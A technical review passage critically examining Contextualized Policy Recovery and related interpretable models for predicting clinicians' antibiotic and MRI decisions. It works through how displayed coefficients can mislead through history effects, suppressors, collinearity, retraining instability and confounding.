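A designer has to choose whether to put age in the encoder or in the weighted sum. If age is in the sum, it has a visible coefficient but can't change the weight on any other input. Putting it in the encoder lets it change every weight, but then, as with asthma in the earlier example, there is no separate coefficient for an auditor to inspect.

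### What the antibiotic weights showed

To find patterns, Deuschel and colleagues plotted each patient-day's list of weights as a point on a two-dimensional map that places similar lists close together. The points formed three clusters. One contained the identical first-day weights. In the second, 99.8% of the points came from patients who had received antibiotics the day before, and in the third, 99.3% came from patients who had not.

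The encoder had thus learned to give yesterday's prescription more weight than anything else in the record. The intercept was positive after a day with antibiotics and negative after a day without, so the model predicted that doctors would continue whatever they were doing. Deuschel and colleagues point out that this fits medical protocols, which rarely suggest courses shorter than five days.

The encoder seems to retain little information about a prescription from two days earlier. Among patients whose treatment stopped early, one group of 240 received antibiotics only on day 1, and another of 232 received them on days 1 and 2. The model's weights for the two groups were similar on day 2, when both had received antibiotics the day before, and diverged on day 3, when only the second group had. On day 4 the weights were similar again, although the second group's last dose was two days earlier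 and the first group's was three.

If so, a much simpler summary of the history might do nearly as well as a recurrent network. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that a model of clinicians' choices needs only the current measurements, the most recent treatment and its result, and simple aggregates of what came before. Deuschel and colleagues fitted two ordinary regressions to second-day data, one for patients who had received antibiotics the day before and one for the rest. Each regression's coefficients looked like averages of the weights the encoder had generated for that group.

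The individual weights are more interesting than the intercept. Earlier studies of this task had named temperature and white cell count as the main reasons for giving antibiotics. In the generated weights, the influence of temperature depended on whether the patient was already on the drug. After a day of treatment, high creatinine lowered the probability of continuing, as in the invented example. Deuschel and colleagues conclude that once doctors have found and started treating an infection, they turn their attention to side effects.

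That reading is sensible, but the weights would look the same if patients with failing kidneys came off antibiotics for another reason, such as a change in the goals of care. The researchers' explanation for potassium is weaker. High potassium was associated with starting antibiotics, which they attribute to the importance of electrolytes in infection, but their specific evidence is about low sodium. High potassium can also be a sign of kidney trouble, which would make it a second marker of the same problem as creatinine.

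### Very small groups

Because the encoder can produce a different equation for every patient and day, Deuschel and colleagues also looked for unusual patients and reported two groups.

The first group, which accounts for seven observations in the training data, consists of patients whose creatinine rose sharply after they started antibiotics. The encoder gave them weights like those of patients not on the drug, so the model predicted that doctors would stop treatment. The outcome in the training data was prescriptions, not kidney failure, so the model could at most have learned that doctors stopped the drug. Deuschel and colleagues write, however, that it identified high creatinine as a severe risk factor for kidney failure.

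The other group is patients under 20, for whom the researchers report a drastic improvement in cross-entropy. They suggest that doctors treat these patients more readily because younger people have fewer other illnesses. The training data had 44 observations from this group, the validation data had 12 and the test data had nine. If the prediction for one of those nine changes from a confident mistake to a confident correct one, its cross-entropy falls from 2.49 to 0.09, which lowers the group's average by about 0.27. Age is also not one of the seven measurements, so the equation has no coefficient for it.

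Both patterns may be real. They are best treated as reasons to read those patients' charts, which a hospital could do in an afternoon.

### What the MRI weights showed

Yao and colleagues warn that a large dataset with few distinct contexts is not enough to train such a model, and the short MRI histories provide few distinct contexts.

Deuschel and colleagues compared three example patients. Two of them had a middling dementia rating and an average hippocampus at the first visit, so the model used identical weights for both at the second. A scan then showed a small hippocampus in one patient, while the other's was still average. At the third visit, the model used a lower intercept and lower weights on the dementia rating for the patient with the small hippocampus, which made another scan less likely. The researchers reason that a small hippocampus already points strongly to dementia, so a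 further scan would add little.

The third patient had an intermediate rating and a large hippocampus at every visit. These results had not settled the diagnosis, so this patient's higher intercept fits the same explanation.

The histories are so short that these stories are easy to follow and the encoder isn't really necessary. The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression for every combination of context features at each visit, and these regressions predicted almost as well as the neural networks.

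### A version with a line for every past measurement

In the basic model, the doctor sees an intercept of 2.0 but no line that attributes it to yesterday's treatment. Deuschel and colleagues therefore built another version, which they call global, that gives every past measurement and action a place in the sum. A running term, μₜ, replaces the intercept:

log-odds = θₜ · xₜ + μₜ

μₜ = α βₜ₋₁ · [xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁] + (1 − α) μₜ₋₁

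βₜ₋₁ is a list of weights for yesterday's measurements and action, which another network generates from the days before yesterday. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly new information displaces old.

To unroll the running term, write bₛ for βₛ · [xₛ, aₛ], the weighted sum for day s, and let μ start at zero on day 1. Substituting one day into the next gives

μ₂ = αb₁

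μ₃ = αb₂ + α(1 − α)b₁

μ₄ = αb₃ + α(1 − α)b₂ + α(1 − α)²b₁

With invented values of α = 0.5, b₁ = 1.2, b₂ = 0.8 and b₃ = 2.0, the running term on day 4 is 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 1.35. Each part is a weighted sum, so a reader could split the 1.0 from day 3 into amounts for that day's temperature, creatinine, antibiotics and so on.

Deuschel and colleagues say that each observation therefore has an exact linear effect. This is true of the bookkeeping, since the lines do add up to the log-odds. It isn't true that changing a past measurement would change the output only by its own line. Yesterday's creatinine also goes into the encoder that sets today's weights. The slope of the log-odds with respect to a past measurement z from yesterday is

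α × (weight on z in βₜ₋₁) + (change in θₜ per unit of z) · xₜ

and the sum displays only the first part. For past measurements, the global version thus has the same problem as RETAIN. Only today's measurements are free of it, because they influence no weights at all.

On the fifth day of the antibiotic data, the largest coefficients in the global model almost always belonged to the most recent observations. The researchers take this as confirmation that the basic version, which displays only the current step, is enough. But the design may be partly responsible for this pattern. The factor (1 − α) shrinks the contribution of older days at every step, so the network would have to learn larger weights for them to keep their influence constant. The global version also predicts antibiotics slightly less well than the basic one.

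POETREE, an earlier readable model by Pace and colleagues, also carries a state from visit to visit. According to Deuschel and colleagues, that state only adds a constant to the output at each step, while the other parameters stay the same. In the invented example, such a model could change the intercept after a day of antibiotics but could not reverse the sign of creatinine's weight.

### Earlier models with changing coefficients

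The idea of letting one variable set the coefficient of another is older than deep learning. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced varying-coefficient models in 1993. In the notation of Yao and colleagues,

y = Σⱼ βⱼ(c) xⱼ + error

where c is the context and each coefficient βⱼ is a function of it. If c is the number of days in hospital, for example, the weight on temperature can fall smoothly as the stay goes on.

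Statisticians usually estimate these functions from neighbouring data points. To find the coefficients for day 3, they fit a regression that gives full weight to patient-days near day 3 and less weight to those further away. This works well when the context is one or two numbers. With a context of 24 numbers, hardly any patient has close neighbours, so there is too little nearby data to fit the regression.

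Splitting patients into groups and fitting a regression to each has a similar weakness. Yao and colleagues point out that such a model gives poor estimates for small groups and cannot handle a new group. A neural network doesn't need neighbours or groups because it learns a formula for the coefficients from all the data at once, but researchers know much less about when that formula is right. Yao and colleagues write that researchers only partly understand the conditions under which a neural network generalises and its coefficients are identifiable.

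Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, moved from smooth functions to neural networks, and Deuschel and colleagues build directly on their framework. The network takes two kinds of input. In one of their tasks, a satellite image of an area sets the weights given to survey answers in predicting whether a household is poor, so the same answer can count differently in a city and in the countryside. The weights depend on the image alone, just as Deuschel and colleagues' weights depend on the history alone.

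Al-Shedivat and colleagues also offered a way to constrain the weights. The designer fixes the size of a dictionary of short weight lists, and the network may only blend entries from it. An auditor can read the whole dictionary and learn what kinds of equation the model can produce. Contextualized Policy Recovery has no such dictionary, and its encoder can produce any weights, so nobody can list the possible equations in advance.

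### When the context predicts the answer by itself

Al-Shedivat and colleagues found that if the context alone predicts the outcome, the network in such models can ignore the measurements. This failure matters a great deal for antibiotics. The network could give every patient who received antibiotics yesterday a large positive intercept and everyone else a large negative one, with weights near zero on everything else. The predictions would be good and the displayed equation would be exact, but the doctor would learn nothing from it about temperature or creatinine.

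The antibiotic data come close to this situation, because yesterday's prescription predicts today's so well. But the weights on creatinine and potassium vary, which suggests that the encoder used the measurements at least to some extent.

A penalty during training can discourage the network from generating weights that decide the outcome regardless of the patient's measurements. The software applies the weights generated for one patient to other patients' measurements and raises the training loss if the answer is nearly always the same. On a toy dataset with two classes, a network trained without this penalty produced one equation for each class, while a network trained with it produced equations that separated the classes by their measurements.

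Al-Shedivat and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much the measurements contribute to accuracy when this penalty works. The bound is (δ − 1)/log|Y| − ε, where δ is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the weights are known, |Y| is the number of possible outcomes and ε is the error rate. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to give antibiotics, δ cannot exceed one bit, so the bound is never above zero and doesn't guarantee that the measurements contribute anything. The penalty might still help, but the training loss that Deuschel and colleagues describe doesn't include it.

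### Weights that depend on the measurements they multiply

Other researchers dropped the separation between context and measurements. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, let the weights depend on the current input itself:

f(x) = θ(x) · x

They warn that without further constraints this model is no more interpretable than any other deep network, even though it looks like a regression. They therefore penalise the difference between the weights, θ(x), and the true slope of f at x. The designer sets the strength of the penalty, and so how much accuracy to give up for stable weights. In Contextualized Policy Recovery, the difference is zero for today's measurements without any penalty, because the weights don't depend on those measurements.

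*Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) uses the same form for tables. It describes a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another model. The hypernetwork takes a row of the table and produces a linear model for that row. Unlike LIME, the method uses this linear model to make the prediction and doesn't have to fit a new regression for each case. The paper argues that the network naturally learns similar weights for similar rows.

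*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can predict correctly and still output misleading weights. Suppose the truth is y = x₁ + 3x₂, and a case has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, so y = 14. The right weights are 1 and 3, but a network that receives x₁ and x₂ can also output 7 and 0, since 7 × 2 is also 14. It could put all the weight on x₁ in every case and predict perfectly, while the weights suggested that x₂ had no effect.

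Hammer and colleagues add that a lasso penalty encourages such solutions because it favors putting everything into one weight. In this example, the penalty would favor 0 and 3.5 over 7 and 0. Both pairs give 14, but 0 and 3.5 have the smallest possible sum of absolute values, while 7 and 0 have a larger sum than 1 and 3. The weights would then misrepresent x₁ instead of x₂.

The problem also occurred in practice. In a simulation with two inputs, the true slopes for one test case were 0.67 and 0.90. The original type of network gave weights of −0.005 and 0.009, and nearly all of its prediction came from the intercept. Anyone who read the weights would have concluded that neither input mattered, even though the network's prediction error was close to the lowest possible.

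To fix this, the researchers create artificial cases between a real case and a similar one, and penalise the network if the real case's weights predict its output badly there. With this penalty, the weights for the same test case were 0.66 and 0.91. On a harder simulated task, in which the output changes in steps, they measured how badly the weights predicted the model's response to small changes. The error was 3.95 for the original network, 3.20 for LIME applied to a black box and 0.13 with the new penalty. In that test, the original network's weights were no more faithful than a post hoc explanation, even though its formula was linear.

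The trick behind the weights 7 and 0 works only if the network receives x₁ and x₂ before it sets the weights. An encoder that reads data only through yesterday doesn't have today's values, but it often has values close to them. If a patient's creatinine has been high and steady for three days, the encoder can put most of creatinine's effect into the intercept, and the creatinine weight will then look too small.

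### Recent clinical and general successors

*ECG-IMN* (Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues, 2026) applies the hypernetwork to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The network takes a ten-second, 12-lead recording and produces a weight for each of 5,000 moments on each lead. The model multiplies each reading by its weight and adds up the results to determine, for instance, whether the patient has had a heart attack. Its AUROC was typically within 2% of a black-box network's.

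Because a cardiologist can't read 60,000 weights, the researchers add up the contributions over short windows, such as half a second, and display the sums as a heat map over the recording. They describe these maps as faithful by design. The contributions do add up to the output, but the model computes the weights from the same signal that they multiply, and it was trained with a lasso penalty. Hammer and colleagues, including three of the researchers, later found that this combination can produce misleading weights.

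Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, chose a middle course. Each measurement has one coefficient for everybody, and a network adjusts it for the individual case. The network that adjusts the coefficient of xⱼ receives every measurement except xⱼ:

f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼ βⱼ (1 + gⱼ(all measurements except xⱼ))

The adjustment is zero when the other measurements are average, so βⱼ is exactly the effect of xⱼ for an otherwise average patient. Deuschel and colleagues' model has no equivalent of βⱼ, because after the first day no single set of coefficients describes every patient.

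NIMO can also represent the rule about fever and white cells that a model with fixed weights for the day would miss. But the individual coefficients are then harder to interpret. In an invented case, let

f = 0.5 × temperature × (1 + white cells) + 0.5 × white cells

The coefficient of white cells is 0.5, but for a patient whose temperature is 1, each extra unit of white cells adds 1.0 because it also raises the coefficient of temperature. Xu and colleagues include this extra term in their formula for the effect of a measurement, but a list of coefficients would leave it out.

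All of these newer networks treat each case separately. To handle a patient's changing history, Yao and colleagues suggest two additional inputs for the encoder, one of which is the pattern of missing measurements. Deuschel and colleagues removed patients with gaps in their data, which a hospital cannot do. An encoder could instead set the weights according to which tests the patient has had, so that a model could learn from hospitals that measure different things.

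The other is text. A language model can turn a doctor's notes into a list of numbers, which can be part of the context. A worrying sentence in the notes could then raise the weight on today's temperature. Using text this way might address the Danish psychologists' complaint that their model ignored what patients had written.

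## What the coefficients explain and what they leave out

The context encoder turns whatever information it receives into a list of weights. Once those weights are fixed, the contribution of each of today's measurements can be calculated exactly. For the treated patient in the earlier example, creatinine was 2 standard deviations above average and had a weight of −0.9, so it lowered the log-odds by 1.8. If the laboratory corrects the reading to 1 standard deviation above average, the doctor can calculate without rerunning the model that the log-odds rise from 0.6 to 1.5 and the probability from 65% to 82%.

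Al-Shedivat and colleagues defend their models by arguing that the network predicts with the same weights it displays, so the explanation is always consistent with the prediction. Post hoc methods cannot guarantee this. The slope of an ordinary neural network may hold only at one point, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that changing a single pixel of an image can produce a very different map of slopes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, for smooth functions with bounded slopes, the slope at one point is uninformative unless the user also knows that it stays nearly the same for similar inputs. A model that is linear at each step avoids this problem for today's measurements.

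### The history has no line of its own

Deuschel and colleagues tested their method on an artificial policy in which the history sets the weight on the current reading. Without its time and noise terms, and with only two days, the policy is

θ = x₁(2a₁ − 1)

log-odds on day 2 = θ × x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the readings on days 1 and 2. The bracket is +1 if the doctor gave antibiotics on day 1 and −1 if not. Three patients with the same reading on day 2 then get very different predictions:

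| Day 1 reading | Antibiotics on day 1 | Day 2 reading | Displayed weight | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | No | 2 | −1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 98% |

The doctor would see one coefficient, for the day 2 reading. The day 1 reading and the day 1 treatment have no coefficients, although changing the treatment alone moves the probability from 88% to 12%.

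The paper does not work through this case, but the slopes follow from the formula. For the first patient, one more unit on day 2 adds 1 to the log-odds, as the display shows, and one more unit on day 1 adds (2a₁ − 1) × x₂ = 2. The prediction is therefore twice as sensitive to the day 1 reading, which the display omits. If the day 2 reading were zero, the day 1 reading would have no effect, so no fixed number could describe its importance.

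Statisticians call a variable an effect modifier if it changes the effect of another variable, and *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) applies the term to the context in models of this kind. A developer could show this modification by changing one past entry and rerunning the encoder. Covering the 24 entries from three earlier days of antibiotic data would take 24 reruns, and covering combinations of entries would take many more.

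### A listed coefficient can have the wrong sign

The global version seems to solve the problem because it gives every past measurement a line. But yesterday's measurements also alter today's weights, as the previous section explained, and older measurements alter the weights on the days in between as well. For a measurement z from day s, the slope of today's log-odds is the sum of three parts:

1. α(1 − α)^(t−1−s) × (weight on z in βₛ)
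2. (change in θₜ per unit of z) · xₜ
3. the sum, over each day r between s and today, of α(1 − α)^(t−1−r) × (change in βᵣ per unit of z) · [xᵣ, aᵣ]

The display lists only the first part.

Suppose today is day 3, α is 0.5, and the model uses only creatinine, with readings of 1, 1 and 2. The weight on day 1 is 0.4. The encoders set the weight on day 2 to −0.6 times the day 1 reading, and today's weight to 0.5 minus 0.4 times the day 1 reading. The lines are then

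day 1: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = +0.1

day 2: 0.5 × (−0.6) × 1 = −0.3

day 3: 0.1 × 2 = +0.2

The lines add up to zero, a probability of 50%. If the creatinine on day 1 had been average instead of high, the first two lines would be zero, today's line would be 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, and the probability would be 73%. The high reading therefore lowered the probability by 23 points, but a doctor looking at the lines would naturally conclude that it had raised the probability slightly.

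Software can compute the full slope automatically, as it does for Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's training penalty. A developer of a global model could print the full slope beside each listed coefficient.

Even the full slope only describes how the model's output changes when someone edits one entry and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. In a real patient, a lower creatinine on day 1 would probably have meant lower readings later, and perhaps different treatment.

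### Recovering known coefficients

With hospital data, nobody knows the true weights. Deuschel and colleagues therefore generated artificial data from a known policy and compared two ways of recovering its weights. They read one set from their own model and got the other by training an ordinary recurrent network and taking the slope of its output with respect to the current observation.

By default, they simulated 200 sequences of 15 steps, with observations drawn at random between −2 and 2. The true weight depended on the observation and action four steps earlier, plus a term that grew with time. They varied one setting at a time: the number of sequences, their length, the lag, and the noise in the weights and in the decisions. For each setting, they simulated three datasets, held out 15% of the sequences, and measured how well the estimated weights and probabilities correlated with the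 true ones. They report that their model recovered the policy and predicted actions better than the recurrent network, but they plot the correlations without stating the size of the advantage.

In another simulation, with 2,000 nine-step sequences, the model recovered the true weights with a slight bias at the high and low ends.

The comparison with the recurrent network depends on whether the slope is that of the probability or of the log-odds, which the paper leaves unclear. The slope of the probability is p(1 − p) × θ. With a true weight of 2, it is 0.5 when the observation is 0 and only 0.035 when the observation is 2. If this slope was used, even a perfect recurrent network would give different slopes for the same true weight, which would lower its correlation with the true weights. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method that made every weight half its true size would get a perfect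 score.

The simulation shows that if doctors decide by a weighted sum of current measurements, with weights set by the history, the method can find those weights from a modest number of sequences. The simulation is not evidence that doctors decide this way, because the researchers built that rule into the data.

Suppose the true log-odds were the product of temperature and white cell count, each measured relative to its average, and the two were independent. The best weighted sum would give both a weight of zero, so both would look irrelevant on the display. Simulations with policies of this kind would show how misleading the coefficients become when the true log-odds are not a weighted sum of the measurements.

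The artificial observations were also independent from one step to the next. A patient's creatinine values are correlated across steps, so an encoder can put part of creatinine's effect into the intercept. The simulation therefore leaves out one of the main reasons for doubting the weights on the antibiotic task.

### Measurements that rise and fall together

In any linear model, including ordinary logistic regression, the data cannot separate the effects of two measurements that nearly always move together. Suppose haemoglobin and haematocrit, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, were always equal. Weights of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 2.0 and −1.4 would then all give the same predictions, and the data would determine only their sum, 0.6. A reader who saw the weights 2.0 and −1.4 would think that the two measurements had opposite effects.

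Less extreme correlations can also cause problems. *Prediction equations of forced oscillation technique* describes a study of breathing resistance in 291 healthy children, in which the correlations between age, weight and height ranged from 0.65 to 0.85. The sign of a variable's coefficient could change depending on which other variables the model included.

Deuschel and colleagues removed haemoglobin for this reason, but part of the weight on potassium may still belong to creatinine, or the reverse. The lasso penalty can reduce the number of non-zero weights, but which of two similar measurements it keeps may be close to arbitrary.

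### Measurements that only correct others

A measurement can also have a large weight without being related to the outcome. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two recording channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly. The weights are 1 and −1, so someone who judged by their size would look for the brain signal in both channels.

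The heartbeat channel is a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the outcome by itself but improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another measurement. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model needs age to detect an unusual reading, so it gives age a weight. A doctor might wrongly conclude from that weight that older or younger people are more likely to have the disease.

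The size of the weight follows from a standard regression formula in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*. For two measurements in standard deviations, the coefficient of the second is

β₂ = (r_y2 − r₁₂ r_y1) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r_y1 and r_y2 are the correlations of the measurements with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Let r_y1 be 0.5, r_y2 be 0 and r₁₂ be 0.6. The first measurement then gets a weight of 0.78 and the second −0.47. Adding the second raises the share of variation that the model explains from 25% to 39%, although the second alone explains nothing.

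More data will not remove the weight on a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, proved that the best possible classifier for a simple two-measurement problem uses the suppressor whenever the noise in the two measurements is correlated. They also showed that most of the explanation methods they analysed assign it importance, so switching to a post hoc method does not avoid the problem. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the problem in non-linear models.

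In a linear-at-each-step model, a suppressor may be hidden in the history. Imagine that doctors ignore a patient's usual creatinine and react only to a rise above it:

log-odds of continuing antibiotics = 1 − (today's creatinine − usual creatinine)

Two patients each have a creatinine reading of 2 today. One has a usual level of 0, so the log-odds are −1 and the probability is 27%. The other has a usual level of 2, so the log-odds are 1 and the probability is 73%. The encoder can represent this rule exactly, with a creatinine weight of −1 for both patients and intercepts of 1 and 3. The display would then show a creatinine contribution of −2 for both, even though the second patient's creatinine gives the doctors no cause for concern. The correction for the patient's usual level is in the intercept, where a reader cannot identify it.

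One proposed remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between that measurement and the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. In the two-measurement problem, the suppressor's covariance is zero. But changing the suppressor would still change the prediction, so a doctor who wants to know what the model computed needs the original weight.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that such examples refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret, a view it attributes to Ribeiro, Rudin and others. That goes too far if interpreting a model means following its calculation, but it is right if it means learning which measurements are related to the outcome. Even then, readable models have an advantage, since Haufe and colleagues accept that a model with few non-zero weights leaves fewer features to investigate.

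### Units and starting points

The size of a coefficient depends on the units of its input. If one standard deviation of creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL, a weight of −0.9 per standard deviation is −0.6 per mg/dL, or about −0.007 per µmol/L, the unit many hospitals use. The prediction is the same, but a doctor who compared −0.007 with a temperature weight of 0.2 would think creatinine barely mattered.

In the second example in the 2013 neuroimaging paper, the best classifier gives a channel with no information about the outcome twice the weight of the informative one. But the uninformative channel varies much less, so its weight per standard deviation is only about 43% of the other's.

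Deuschel and colleagues standardised their inputs, which makes the weights easier to compare but means that zero is the average for the patients in the data. The average creatinine in intensive care may be far from healthy. Choosing a different zero also changes the intercept. In the earlier example, the intercept is −1.5 for the patient who did not receive antibiotics yesterday and 2.0 for the one who did, a difference of 3.5. If zero creatinine meant one standard deviation below average instead, the intercepts would be −1.6 and 2.9, a difference of 4.5, but the predictions would be exactly the same. So how much of the history's influence appears in the intercept depends partly on where zero is set.

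### Training the model again

Two neural networks trained on the same data can end with different weights because training starts from random numbers. Suppose one network gives temperature and white cell count weights of 0.8 and 0.5, while the other gives them 0.5 and 0.8. For a patient with both readings at 1, the sum is 1.3 either way. If most patients have similar values for the two readings, the networks will be about equally accurate, but the main reason given for the recommendation will be temperature in the first and white cell count in the second.

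Equally good models can make the same prediction from different features, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. In biology, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity identify different genes as important.

*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) turns five prediction models for heart transplants into nomograms, charts on which a doctor adds up points to find a risk. Repeating the conversion with three random starting points changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. For two of the five models, the final charts used the same terms every time. But for a neural network, the number of terms ranged from 19 to 26, and the overlap between the lists was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical lists.

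An individual's predictions can also shift. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) refitted models many times on simulated data and on clinical data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments. The predicted risks for the same patient varied more across neural networks than across logistic regressions. When each refit used a new training sample, the risks varied less with samples of 5,000 patients than with samples of 500.

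Deuschel and colleagues trained a neural network encoder on about 2,900 patients, so its weights may well vary in the same way. They resampled their data ten times but reported the spread only for the accuracy scores. The error bars on their coefficient charts show how much the weights differ between patients in a group, not how uncertain any one patient's weights are. A hospital could train the model ten times and display the range for each coefficient. If the sign of the potassium weight changed from run to run, doctors shouldn't draw conclusions from it.

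### Association and cause

A stable coefficient can be a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed the measurement. *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts* (Janse, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2025) uses the Kidney Failure Risk Equation as an example. In this equation, a lower ratio of albumin to creatinine gives a lower predicted risk. But lowering a patient's ratio may not reduce their risk by as much as the prediction falls, for three reasons. The new prediction is based on people who may differ from this patient in other ways. Lowering the ratio takes time, during which the risk continues to accumulate. And the ratio may not be a cause of kidney failure.

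Researchers themselves sometimes mistake predictors for causes. *Prediction or causality?*, a review of observational studies, found that 14 of 47 prediction studies interpreted their predictors causally, often by suggesting that doctors change those predictors to improve a patient's prognosis.

Putting many variables in one model adds a problem that epidemiologists call the Table 2 fallacy. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* traces the name to a 2013 article by Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland. Each coefficient describes a variable's association with the outcome when the other variables are held constant. If age harms patients partly by damaging their kidneys, a model that also includes creatinine removes that part from the age coefficient. The creatinine coefficient may still reasonably estimate a full effect, so the two coefficients mean different things even though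 they appear in the same table.

*Lost without a cause* discusses a study of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million people that put all the potential risk factors into one regression. Current smokers appeared to have a lower risk than people who had never smoked. The researchers cautioned against interpreting this causally, but some readers did, and policies based on such interpretations may have put vulnerable people at greater risk.

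*Common pitfalls in critical care research* recommends that causal studies not present the coefficients of variables included only for adjustment. Clinicians using a model that is linear at each step see a table of mutually adjusted coefficients, with a new table for each patient and day.

An imitation model predicts what the doctor did, which raises two separate causal questions. One is whether a different white cell count would have changed the doctor's decision, and the other is whether the decision helped the patient. We may be unable to answer either from the coefficient. Suppose doctors look only at a bacterial culture, which the model doesn't receive, and continue antibiotics whenever it is positive. Half of the cultures are positive. The white cell count is high in 80% of patients with a positive culture and in 20% of the others. Doctors will therefore continue treatment for 80% of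 patients with a high count and 20% of those with a low one. The coefficient for a high count will be about 2.8, even though no doctor considered the count.

### Weights that describe practice

As in any imitation model, the weights also reflect the doctors' mistakes. If doctors at a hospital routinely continue antibiotics two days too long, the encoder will learn a high intercept for patients who are already receiving the drug. Someone who used the prediction as advice would then repeat the mistake.

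Deuschel and colleagues say that their models recover best-practice treatment policies. The weights fit some medical guidance, but judging whether the practice is good requires comparing the weights with guidelines or patients' outcomes.

A weight may also not match how any actual doctor decides. If half the doctors treat high potassium as a reason to give antibiotics and the other half treat it as an equally strong reason not to, a model without data on which doctor is on duty will give potassium a weight near zero. A clinician reading the display could wrongly conclude that the doctors ignore potassium.

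### When a partial account may be enough

An explanation that covers only today's measurements could be adequate if those measurements largely determine the decision. Deuschel and colleagues argue that they do, citing the large coefficients on recent observations in their global model. But those coefficients don't show how past entries affect later weights.

The paper's other results are hard to reconcile with ignoring the patient's history. Logistic regression on current measurements did much worse than an LSTM on the antibiotic task, so most of what makes the doctors' decisions predictable is evidently in the history.

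A better defence is that the screen could easily mention yesterday's prescription, which the doctor already knows about and which seems to be the most influential past event. It could show that the sum starts at 2.0 because the patient is on antibiotics and would otherwise start at −1.5. If little else in the history matters, this addition would make the partial account nearly complete.

Developers don't need to understand the encoder to test whether the model's predictions depend on a patient's history beyond yesterday's treatment. They can keep the patient's measurements for today and swap in the history of another patient who received the same treatment yesterday. If the predictions hardly changed over many such swaps, doctors could safely ignore the rest of the history for this task. In a disease where a drug reaction months ago should still affect treatment, the same display could leave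 out the main reason for the recommendation.

### How the model does on clinicians' demands

Judged against the eight demands from the interviews, the basic version does well on the calculation itself and poorly on most of what surrounds it:

| Demand | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show what moved the output | Partly | Exact for today's measurements, but the history has no lines |
| Show change over time and the patient's normal values | No | The display compares readings with the average patient |
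| Use familiar inputs that fit medical knowledge | Partly | Doctors know the inputs, but correlations and suppressors can make the weights misleading |
| Indicate certainty and similar patients | No | A single set of weights shows neither |
| State what the model left out | Partly | A short list of inputs makes gaps easier to notice, but doctors have to notice them |
| Help with the next step | No | The weights don't separate causes from signs of risk |
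| Give reasons a clinician can repeat | Partly | A doctor can report what counted for or against treatment, but not why it should |
| Fit into the time available | Probably | The antibiotic model has only seven measurements and an intercept |

Developers could reduce several of these gaps without changing the model. They could add the patient's previous readings and the range of each weight over repeated training runs, and they could rerun the encoder to show what difference yesterday's treatment made. But each addition would lengthen the display, and clinicians in the interviews wanted something they could read quickly. Separating causes from signs of risk would take new evidence as well as a better display.

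## Whether transparency costs accuracy

A readable model may predict less well than a black box because it is less expressive, meaning that it can represent fewer relations between inputs and outputs. One way to find its limits is to look for a clinical rule that the model cannot reproduce with any choice of weights. Such a limit lowers accuracy only if doctors follow a rule of that kind and the data contain enough examples for a more flexible model to learn it.

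### What a weighted sum cannot represent

Both a very high and a very low white cell count can indicate infection, and Pace and colleagues cite both as recognised grounds for antibiotics. Suppose doctors give antibiotics to 80% of patients whose count is two standard deviations above average, and to 80% of those whose count is two below. If a model computes the log-odds of treatment as a weighted sum, its value at the average count must lie halfway between its values at the two extremes. Both extremes have log-odds of 1.4, so the model also gives a patient with an average count log-odds of 1.4, which is an 80% probability of antibiotics.

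Adding a squared term lets a logistic model give a high probability at both extremes of the count. If the log-odds are −1 + 0.6 × count², with count measured from its average, the probability is 80% at either extreme (count = ±2) and 27% at the average.

The rule mentioned earlier, that a fever matters only if the white cells are also high, fails for a similar reason. In a weighted sum,

log-odds(fever and high count) = log-odds(fever only) + log-odds(high count only) − log-odds(neither)

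If a linear model with no interaction term has log-odds of −2 for patients with neither fever nor a high count, and also for patients with only one of these signs, its log-odds for patients with both must be −2 too, a probability of 12%. Adding the term 4 × fever × high count, with each sign coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, raises the log-odds for patients with both to 2 and the probability to 88%.

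A designer can add squares and products of the measurements to a model that is linear at each step, but the display gets longer. Seven measurements have 7 squares and 21 products, so adding them all would increase the number of weights from eight to 36.

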